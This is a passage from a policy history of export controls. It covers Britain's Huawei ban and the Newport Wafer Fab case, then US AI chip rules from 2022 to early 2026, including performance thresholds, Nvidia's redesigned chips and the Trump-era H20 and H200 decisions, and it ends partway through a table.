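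Martin repeated the argument to MPs that September, after he had left the government. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), the chair, Greg Clark, asked him why Britain had not waited to see what supply chain Huawei built. Martin answered that it would probably be entirely Chinese, which the NCSC could not possibly evaluate, and that operators could not wait years to build their networks. He said there was a viable way to keep assuring the equipment already in place.

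People who think politics drove the ban also have evidence. Verdict reported that Huawei had asked for time to study the rule, and that its British vice-president, Jeremy Thompson, told MPs the company had got round the 2019 listing in about six months without interrupting supplies. In an article reprinted by the Taipei Times (2020), the Observer reported that officials had privately told Huawei the ban was partly "geopolitical" and might be reconsidered if Trump lost the election. Bloomberg noted that the Observer did not say how it knew this, and that Trump claimed credit for the ban. Relations with China had also soured over the pandemic and the security law Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in June 2020. The Asia Business Daily's *Former Senior UK Official Says US Pressure Behind Huawei 5G Equipment Ban* quotes the former business secretary Vince Cable, who later said that Britain banned Huawei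 because the Americans told it to. But Cable left office in 2015 and took no part in the decision.

Each reading seems to explain a different part of the ban. The American rule is enough to explain why Britain stopped buying new equipment, since the NCSC advised against nearly all of it, but it doesn't explain the order to remove equipment already installed. The NCSC had considered removing all Huawei equipment and found that the danger to the networks far outweighed the risk of leaving it in place. Ministers could fairly reply that the NCSC had warned against removing it quickly, and that they had allowed seven years and left 4G alone. But the published advice doesn't recommend removal, and the rebels had demanded it in March. Ministers most likely set the 2027 deadline because they needed the rebels' votes for the telecoms security bill.

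The two readings also overlap, because the technical fact that changed the advice was an American policy aimed at Huawei. The NCSC took this into account, predicting that Washington would keep changing the rule until it worked. *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, on Telecoms.com, found the new rationale plausible but thought it made the January position look flimsy. That criticism is fair, because in January the NCSC had noted that the American listing might affect Huawei's future supplies, yet it based a long-term policy on the listing getting no worse.

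It is fairly clear from the published record that ministers followed the NCSC's advice in January, and that in July they followed it on new equipment and went beyond it on old equipment. The record is better than in any of the American cases so far, because the NCSC published its reasoning and its former head answered questions on it. The National Security Council's papers remain secret, so outsiders cannot compare the published advice with what the NCSC first told ministers.

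Parliament passed the telecoms security law in November 2021. A year later the government turned the Huawei policy into legal orders, which kept the 2027 date but gave operators until the end of 2023, 11 months longer than planned, to remove Huawei from their core networks. Martin's forecast was largely right. By 2023 Huawei was selling phones with advanced processors made in China, and British inspectors had no way to examine that supply chain. Britain ended up with the two-supplier market that the NCSC had wanted to avoid.

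### Newport Wafer Fab

The next dispute produced far less evidence. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, took full control of Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales, Britain's largest chip factory. The plant made fairly old-fashioned power chips for cars and other products. The business department did not intervene at first. Tom Tugendhat, the Conservative chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, called publicly for a review, and within days Johnson told MPs that he had asked his national security adviser, Stephen Lovegrove, to look at the deal.

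Months passed without a published result. In April 2022 Politico, citing unnamed officials, reported that Lovegrove had found too little security risk to justify blocking the sale. Tugendhat's committee criticised the government that week for its handling of the case and said it had seen no sign of a proper review. In May the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, opened a formal investigation under the National Security and Investment Act, which had come into force in January and let ministers examine deals going back to November 2020. Tugendhat had become security minister by November 2022, when Grant Shapps, by then business secretary, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the factory, the share it had bought in 2021.

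If Politico was right, the government reversed its first expert view after parliamentary pressure, though the pressure may not explain the change. The new law gave ministers wider powers than they had in July 2021, so the formal investigation may have considered a different question. The published reasons concerned the factory's possible future work, such as a return to compound semiconductors, which use materials other than silicon and have military uses, and its links to other chip companies in South Wales. An adviser could have judged the existing chips harmless and still shared both concerns. Because the government published neither Lovegrove's review nor the later assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether ministers overruled him, received different advice or asked him something else.

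Nexperia agreed in November 2023 to sell the Newport factory to an American company, Vishay, for $177 million, more than it had reportedly paid. The United States put Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025 the Dutch government temporarily took control of Nexperia over fears that Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. Both actions made the worry about Wingtech look more reasonable, although neither government was assessing the chips made in Newport.

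## 2022 to January 2025: chip controls written by a small circle of officials

A small group of officials in Washington planned and issued the broadest controls on technology sales to China in decades, with no scandal to prompt them. They did so within the 16 months that British ministers took to settle the future of one old-fashioned chip factory in Wales.

BIS published the controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to send China the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), including chips made abroad with American technology. They also covered tools for making advanced chips and stopped American citizens and residents from helping China's most advanced chip factories without permission. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks, so a country short of chips should fall behind in AI.

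### From spring briefings to an October rule

Ana Swanson and Edward Wong of the New York Times interviewed two dozen current and former officials and executives for an early account of how the chip rule was written, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Most of their sources spoke anonymously within days of the rule's release, and the officials among them had an interest in making the rule look careful and necessary.

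According to that account, intelligence reports said that China was using supercomputers and AI to develop stealth and hypersonic weapons and to try to read the US government's most secret messages. Officials debated for months how to respond. The sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine tested how powerful such economic tools could be. In the spring of 2022, the officials told American executives what they had in mind.

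They also spent months trying to persuade allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make chip tools, to announce restrictions at the same time. None did, and the United States went ahead alone. Officials told the reporters that some allies wanted similar measures but feared Chinese retaliation. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their own tools in 2023, which gives that claim some support, but their companies kept selling to Chinese factories in the meantime.

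The public had no say in the controls beforehand because the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Companies had to suspend some of their work in China at once, according to Ambrose's *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (2022). The controls also surprised Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and its lobbyists made little headway in Washington, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Executives may have heard the aim of the controls in the spring, but not the thresholds.

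Nvidia's failure fits poorly with Culpepper's argument that business does best when the public isn't paying attention. Hardly any voters were following chip thresholds in 2022, yet Nvidia, which had the most at stake, still lost. It had better engineers than the government, but the White House already wanted the control and had its own sources of advice.

### Who wrote it, and what they had read

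Under ECRA the decision belonged to the Commerce Department, where Gina Raimondo was secretary and Alan Estevez ran BIS, but the strategy came from the White House. Ambrose calls Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, an architect of the rule. Sullivan set out the reasoning at a technology conference three weeks before the rule appeared, and Steinfeld (2025) cites his remarks as the statement of the policy's goals. Sullivan said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals but now needed as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

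This broke with the 1990s, when officials kept raising the supercomputer threshold. By Sullivan's reasoning, officials should keep a threshold fixed so that the gap between what Americans and Chinese can buy grows every year.

Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, told the ChinaTalk podcast that the rule regulated more or less every input to the technologies in Sullivan's speech (Schneider and Zhang 2022, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*). Wolf is a partner at a law firm that advises exporters, and complicated rules bring such firms work, but he had no evident reason to exaggerate this point.

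Several of Sullivan's staff had worked on the subject at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official on the National Security Council, had been a fellow there. Saif Khan, who joined Chhabra's team, and Ben Buchanan, who also moved to the White House, had been fellows too. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, coordinated technology and security policy at the White House until mid-2022.

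Khan had already published much of the groundwork for the 2022 rule. In a 2020 paper, he and Carrick Flynn argued that the United States and its allies should restrict sales of chipmaking tools, because China could not build advanced factories without them and would have to keep importing chips from democracies. The rule restricted those tools, as the paper had proposed, but also cut off the best AI chips, so China could neither make nor buy them.

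Outside analysts therefore influenced the rule mostly by becoming officials. In the supercomputer case, by contrast, auditors could later check the rule against the published Stanford study. Swanson and Wong describe no role for BIS's technical advisory committees, whose company engineers would have had strong reasons to object.

Eric Slesinger, a former government employee who now invests in defence companies, guessed in the ChinaTalk post *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine* that the group was a small White House team that had protection from above, brought in outside specialists, moved quickly and avoided the press. He says he had no inside knowledge, so his account is weak evidence, although the facts that anyone can check are consistent with it.

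### Letters in August

Before the rule was ready, BIS told Nvidia by is-informed letter on 26 August 2022 that it now needed licences to export its A100 chip and the faster, forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, got a similar letter. The letters soon became public, as Nvidia told investors within a week that about $400 million of that quarter's sales were at risk.

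Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, explains in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* that the disclosure caused weeks of criticism and confusion because outsiders could see only part of the policy. The full rule came six weeks after the letters. The criticism seems unlikely to have produced it, because the talks with allies had been going on for months. The letters probably served to stop Chinese companies from stockpiling chips while BIS finished the text.

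### The first test and the chips that passed under it

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it crossed both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS measured processing power by multiplying the number of operations the chip could do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. Multiplying by bits puts chips on a common scale, because an operation on 16-bit numbers does roughly twice the work of one on 8-bit numbers. BIS set the data exchange threshold at 600 gigabytes a second.

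The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Officials had evidently set both thresholds with that chip in mind.

Nvidia needed to get under only one threshold to sell its chips legally in China. It cut the A100's chip-to-chip speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processors unchanged and sold the result there as the A800. It made a similar change to the H100, whose links run at 900 gigabytes a second, and called the new version the H800.

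The slower links hampered Chinese buyers, but perhaps not by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an H100 spends 80 milliseconds of each training step calculating and 20 exchanging data. At 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, the exchange takes 45 milliseconds, so the step takes 125 instead of 100. A buyer can make up the difference with a quarter more chips or with better software. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model that came close to the best American ones, on 2,048 H800s.

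### Total processing performance

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped chip-to-chip speed from the test and kept the measure of processing power, which it now called total processing performance (TPP). It added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

For chips meant for data centres, a licence became necessary, with a presumption of denial for China, in either of two situations:

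- The chip's TPP is 4,800 or more.
- Its TPP is 1,600 or more and its density is 5.92 or more.

The density threshold stops a manufacturer from avoiding the controls by cutting a strong chip into pieces. If Nvidia divided an H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at about 19 and the quarters would still need licences.

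BIS also created a less restricted tier below this one for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell these chips to China after notifying BIS, unless BIS then required a full licence application.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Chip-to-chip speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
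|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Not yet made | Free |

The table uses Nvidia's published specifications. Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 is 32 points short of 2,400, the level at which its density of 2,368 / 814 = 2.9 would have put it in the weaker band. That density is too low for the rule to cover the chip at a lower TPP. The H20's die is full-sized, but Nvidia left about 85 per cent of the H100's processing power unused.

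Rhodium Group's *All In* interpreted the 2023 rule as a warning to chip companies not to design products for China, because the rules would eventually cover those products too. In December 2023, Raimondo similarly told a defence conference that if a company redesigned a chip to get around her limits, she would control it the next day. Nvidia began selling the H20 in 2024, and BIS did not restrict it during the rest of Biden's term. A letter restricted it in April 2025, but the president later reversed that decision.

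TPP also leaves out memory speed, one of the H20's strengths. Running a trained model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its own memory than on how fast it can calculate. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The chip must read a 70-gigabyte model roughly once for each word the model writes, so in theory an H20 could write 57 words a second for a single user, compared with 48 for an H100. The MTOPS measure of the 1990s had the same weakness.

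As a limit on training, the frozen threshold did what Sullivan wanted. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chip's lead over any chip held at a fixed limit grows 4.3-fold in three years. They put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, falling to 3.54 times under the recent loosening. That 6.7-fold drop matches the ratio of the H200's TPP (the same as the H100's) to the H20's, so allowing one better chip, the H200, removed most of the gap.

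Observers differ on the wider effect on China. Steinfeld thinks the controls appear to have hurt the Chinese chip industry considerably. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, wrote a year after the first rule that its loopholes had let Chinese firms make strategically important advances in manufacturing. Both can be right, because the controls could raise China's costs without stopping its best factory.

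### What pressure added between the two rules

By October 2023, House Republicans were demanding tougher controls, Huawei had embarrassed Washington with a new phone, and reporters had found smuggled Nvidia chips on sale in China. The dates make it doubtful that these pressures led to the second rule.

Estevez had said within weeks of the first rule that more controls were coming. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce was preparing to restrict the A800 and might act as early as July. That month Reuters described vendors in Shenzhen selling small numbers of banned A100s. In late August Nvidia disclosed that BIS had begun requiring licences for some of its chips in other regions, including parts of the Middle East, through which they might reach China. Officials had therefore started work on two main changes in the October 2023 rule, closing the A800 gap and widening the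 list of countries, before the autumn's political campaign began.

Huawei put its Mate 60 Pro phone on sale on 29 August, while Raimondo was visiting China. Analysts who took it apart found a fairly advanced processor that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made despite the controls. In September the chairs of two House committees, Michael McCaul of Foreign Affairs and Mike Gallagher of the committee on competition with China, joined other Republicans in asking BIS to cut off Huawei and SMIC completely. In early October the two chairs pressed the White House to close the gaps in the 2022 rule.

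BIS did not impose the complete cut-off Republicans wanted, but the following May it revoked some suppliers' licences to sell to Huawei, after Huawei launched a laptop with an Intel processor and Republicans complained again. The phone was evidence about China's chip factories and had little to do with AI chips, so it was more relevant to the companion rule on chipmaking tools, which BIS tightened on the same day.

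Pressure from Congress may still have affected the timing. Schneider thought that the Biden administration had become reluctant to impose tough controls after the row over a Chinese balloon in early 2023 and now wanted steadier relations with Beijing. Three cabinet secretaries visited China that summer, and the change that might have come in July came in October. With the phone in the news and the first anniversary of the controls approaching, another postponement would have been harder to defend. If so, officials started work on the change because of the A800 and finished it partly because of Congress.

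Press reports had more influence in 2024. Reporters traced banned chips to Chinese universities and military institutes, and analysts found that a processor made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was in a Huawei AI product. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how Chinese firms had used shell companies and intermediary chip designers to get around the restrictions. BIS wrote to TSMC in November 2024, and in January 2025 it required chip factories worldwide to check who their customers were.

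### The AI Diffusion Rule

That January, a week before Biden left office, BIS also issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The controls had at first covered China and a handful of other countries, but the new rule would extend them to the whole world. It set how many chips a country could have, where companies could put them and how they must guard them, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains. It was again an interim final rule. It took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO.

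The rule put countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred.
- Everyone else, about 150 countries, faced limits.

A country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, not counting imports under several special programmes. That equals about 49,900 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. A single buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of the country's allowance. Large cloud companies could apply for approval to build more, provided they kept most of their computing power in the top tier.

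BIS also placed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A guest on a Lawfare (2025) podcast pointed out that no publicly known model had reached the threshold for these controls.

The argument for the rule was that American companies and their allies controlled nearly every step in making AI chips, so Washington could set the terms on which other countries built data centres. On the day the rule was released, the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described it as one of the Biden administration's most ambitious economic policies. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told Lawfare that the rule was a bet, and that other countries would find it very hard to build a separate supply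 chain because the existing one was so narrow and specialised.

### The researchers and their money

Lennart Heim of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, was the rule's best-known interpreter. His RAND paper on the framework, partly preserved on Longterm Wiki, came out on 14 January, the day after the rule. He also explained the rule on the Lawfare podcast with Egan, with whom he had written in 2023 about making cloud companies check their customers. He appeared on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* with Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant who used to represent the American chip industry.

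Heim published his paper a day after the complicated rule came out, but neither his speed nor his sympathy for the rule shows that he helped draft it. The press had described the three tiers the week before, and he had studied computing power as a policy tool for years.

There is stronger evidence about RAND's role in a different document, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order*, summarising a Politico investigation, reports that RAND gave extensive advice on the order, including its drafting. Earlier that year, RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wants governments to guard against catastrophic risks from AI and has ties to the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Matheny was RAND's president by then. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce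 Committee, wrote to RAND to ask about its part in the order.

The officials who wrote the chip rules faced a similar complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* found that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan after he joined the government. CSET, his employer there, had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its budget. The foundation also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in federal departments and congressional offices.

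RAND replied that sharing research and expertise with policymakers is its job. In Buchanan's case, the government reimbursed Georgetown every month under a law meant to let agencies borrow specialists, so the foundation wasn't paying his salary while he worked on policy. The critics had interests too. Technology companies help fund the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which attacked the Diffusion Rule the day it came out, and Nvidia, another critic, was speaking on its own behalf.

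The critics established that one donor had paid for much of the field, but they did not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Chip controls also appealed to many people in the Pentagon who had never heard of Open Philanthropy. The ties between officials and the outsiders best placed to criticise them seem a more serious concern. When Allen interviewed Buchanan at CSIS in December 2024, he recalled that the two of them had been early enthusiasts for AI policy together (CSIS 2024). Officials and these outsiders had often been colleagues, so agreement between them was weak evidence that a rule would work, and Nvidia's engineers found the hole in the 2022 test within weeks.

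### Objections, withdrawal and repeal

Most of the open opposition to the Diffusion Rule came from companies and allies that objected to its restrictions. CSET notes that Nvidia and Oracle, which builds data centres around the world, objected strongly. Anthropic supported the rule, which would have limited its Chinese competitors' access to chips. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, going by the list of exempt countries in The National (2025). Poland, a NATO ally, was in the middle tier with the Gulf states, and the European Commission complained at once.

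ITIF (2025) predicted that countries told to choose between the United States and China might not choose the United States. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that the rule's limits would reduce demand for American chips and encourage other countries to build systems without them. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that in April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Howard Lutnick, Trump's new Commerce Secretary, to withdraw the rule, arguing that buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes.

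In the short run those substitutes barely existed. Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Egan's bet therefore looked good for a few years. Over ten years the objectors may have had the better argument, since 150 resentful countries would give Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market.

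On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Companies had raised the first two objections and allies had raised the third.

However, a press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule stayed on the books while BIS declined to enforce it. Exporters had to guess which parts still applied. According to Pillsbury, Senator Warren asked Congress's auditors in November 2025 whether the announcement was itself a rule. Commerce sent a draft replacement to other departments in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

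BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after saying it would, in a rule issued during the Megaspeed scandal. The rescission ended the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and the approval programme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

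In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that repeal might only move the problems the rule was meant to solve. It named Malaysia and Thailand as smuggling hotspots that would probably need their own controls. When BIS later repealed the rule, it added new licence requirements for both countries, citing the risk of diversion.

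## 2025 to January 2026: the president reopens chip sales to China

Biden's officials never restricted the H20, so the decision passed to President Trump. In his first year back in office, his administration banned the chip, allowed it again in exchange for a share of the revenue, and then opened the way for sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing power. BIS issued the letters, licences and rules, but Trump made the main decisions. Much of the public information about the advice he got comes from unnamed officials.

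### The DeepSeek alarm

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot whose quality frightened American investors, and Nvidia's shares fell 16 per cent in a week. Fortune (2025) reported that officials began looking into whether DeepSeek had bought banned chips through Singapore. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the end of that week. An unnamed person said that the two sides had planned the meeting for weeks and that DeepSeek had not prompted it.

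In February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20. Chinese companies expected a ban and reportedly bought $16 billion of the chips in the first three months of the year. That figure probably included undelivered orders, since Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April.

### The April ban

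Two unnamed sources in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) said a control on the H20 was ready by early April. On 4 April Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. The sources said the White House then shelved the control, and one linked this to Nvidia's promise to invest in American data centres.

NPR published that story on 9 April. On the same day, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Five days later, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. NPR's sources were either wrong or out of date within hours, which is a reason to be cautious about the other anonymous accounts from that year.

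The terms of the April requirement are the best evidence of technical work in the sequence. They covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, its speed of exchanging data with other chips, or a combination of the two. BIS's main measure, TPP, leaves out both, so somebody in the government had evidently studied what made the H20 useful. Officials told Nvidia they were worried the chip could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. But they published no assessment, and Commerce said only that it was acting on "the President's directive".

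The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had a similar worry. It argued that the Chinese company Tencent had already put H20s into a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of existing controls on supercomputers. Nellis and Freifeld quoted this argument on 15 April in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, six days after the government told Nvidia about the restriction.

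The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) came out a day later. The committee's leaders from both parties said that DeepSeek had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, some of which it might have got by evading American controls. They also accused Huang of ordering a chip designed to exploit gaps in the rules, and wrote to Nvidia for details of its sales in China and South-East Asia. The report came out too late to have caused the ban, but members of Congress had been asking for one for weeks.

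Nvidia warned investors that the requirement would cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) later reported a charge of $4.5 billion.

### The July reversal

Huang spent the next three months trying to undo the ban. He met Trump, testified before Congress and worked closely with David Sacks, an investor who had become the White House adviser on AI, according to a New York Times account summarised by Fortune (2025). He also travelled to the Middle East with the president and helped him negotiate the sale of 500,000 chips to the United Arab Emirates.

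In July Huang argued in the Oval Office that the H20 was less powerful than the chips Nvidia sold in the United States, and Trump agreed to lift the ban. Two people familiar with the meeting told reporters that it lasted nearly an hour and that Sacks was there to support Huang. Nvidia then announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licences.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons for the sales. He said the United States should keep its best chips and stay a step ahead, and he linked them to a trade agreement with China on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. Trump later called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, had told NPR in April that the H20 was better than many, perhaps most, Chinese chips.

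None of these reasons addressed the supercomputer risk that officials had cited in April, and the chip had not changed. No advice from BIS's engineers, the Pentagon or the Energy Department's laboratories is public. If the magnets were the main reason, engineers' views of the H20 would hardly have affected the outcome.

### Fifteen per cent

Nvidia had its assurance but still no licences, so Huang went back to the White House in August. By Trump's later account, reported in The New York Times' *Trump Has Made Himself Commander in Chief of the Chip Industry*, Trump asked for 20 per cent of the revenue, Huang asked for 15, and Trump accepted. Two days later the administration granted the licences. AMD agreed to the same terms for its MI308 chip.

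The government had never before charged for export licences in this way. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA bars officials from charging a fee for considering a licence application. According to Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025), Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Associated Press that the payment was plainly a tax. He said that trading security for revenue amounted to cutting the defence budget. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the China committee, demanded to know the legal basis.

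At the end of August, Nvidia's finance chief called the 15 per cent the government's "expectation" and said officials had published no regulation requiring it, Gordon (2025) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was nevertheless presenting the arrangement as a model for other industries.

Democrats wanted Huang to testify about the deal, but no Republican would support them, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*. The China committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, openly opposed the H20 sales, but Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who favoured tighter limits on chip exports, said through a spokesperson that he trusted the president's judgement.

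### The advisers win one

Trump had said in August that he might also allow a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation. The question came up again before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) cites current and former officials who said Trump wanted to discuss Huang's request with Xi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump the sales would strengthen China's AI data centres and threaten national security. Lutnick and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, also opposed the sales.

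Trump confirmed to reporters on the flight home that he had left Blackwell out of the talks, but the account of the advice he received comes from the unnamed officials. Rubio's argument was about what the chips could do. He may have got it from specialists, though nobody has reported that he did. Lutnick defended the H20 sales in July and opposed selling Blackwell in October, which is consistent with his stated aim of selling China only older chips.

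### The H200

The H200 was a compromise between the H20 and Blackwell. On 21 November Bloomberg reported that officials were discussing its sale to China, and Lutnick confirmed three days later that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself. Huang met Trump on 3 December to talk about export controls. On 8 December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 per cent going to the government. He said Xi had responded favourably.

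The only reported technical assessment was about Huawei, a Chinese competitor. According to one person cited in Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), Trump concluded that the sale carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market, and chose one they estimated would keep American customers 18 months ahead.

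According to Tom's Hardware, officials reportedly studied Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and concluded that Huawei could make a few million of those chips in 2026. Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to match Nvidia's rival system, which uses 72, so how the two companies compare depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

Three million chips would fill about 7,800 CloudMatrix systems, while the 600,000 that Huawei was reportedly preparing to make would fill about 1,560. Kessler, the head of BIS, had said Huawei could make at most 200,000 in 2025. Khawam cites an estimate for 2026 that works out at roughly 450,000 H200-equivalents from all Chinese factories, much closer to 600,000 than to three million. The officials' review is not public, so outsiders can't tell what justified the figure of three million.

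Commerce sent licence applications to State, Energy and Defense only after Trump's announcement, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. Specialists at those departments could comment on particular sales, but Trump would settle any dispute, and he had already told Xi that he would allow sales.

### The case for selling and the case against

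Sacks wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips, because Washington could then use the supply as leverage. He argued that if Chinese companies couldn't buy from Nvidia, they would buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which would use the money to catch up. Nvidia made the same point by comparing chips to 5G networks, in which the United States lost its lead and Huawei became a major supplier. Supporters added that Nvidia would keep its best chips for Americans, that the sales would pay for research and jobs, and that the Treasury would collect a quarter of the price.

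The research argument is the weakest of these. Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, but Nvidia's revenue was already growing by 69 per cent a year in the spring of 2025, so it was not short of money for research. Taking customers from Huawei matters more, if Chinese companies would buy fewer Huawei chips as a result.

Opponents replied that computing power was what Chinese AI companies lacked most. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called this shortage the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States in AI. Some Chinese developers said much the same. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) put the H200 at least a generation ahead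 of the best Chinese chips, so selling it would give China something it couldn't make, even though it was a generation behind the best American chips.

Meeks and Warren made the legal case in a letter to Kessler on 22 December. They cited the ECRA clause on military potential and the Justice Department's recent description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications". The department has reason to stress the danger because it prosecutes chip smugglers, but the description still came from the administration itself. In the letter, which Fox News reported, the two Democrats also complained that BIS had just approved about $1 billion of AI chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia despite their close ties with China. They asked for the reasons for the decision by 12 January.

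Both sides' arguments depend on how many chips Huawei can make. If it could make millions of good chips in 2026, refusing to sell the H200 would hurt Nvidia a great deal and China little. If it could make a few hundred thousand, the sales would relieve a real shortage, and Chinese companies could buy American chips while Huawei still sold everything it made. Most public estimates support the second possibility, so the opponents' argument was stronger on the available evidence.

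### Who could reach the president

Bloomberg had reported the H200 discussions 17 days before Trump's announcement, and legislators of both parties had spent months objecting to chip sales. Trump loosened controls during this outcry, when political scientists would expect officials to tighten them. Moolenaar asked Lutnick for a briefing by 15 January (Roy 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*). BIS sent its new rule for publication on 13 January, and the rule took effect on the day of Moolenaar's deadline.

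Huang's meetings are a better guide to the timing:

| Huang's contact with Trump | Next decision | Sign of technical work |
|---|---|---|
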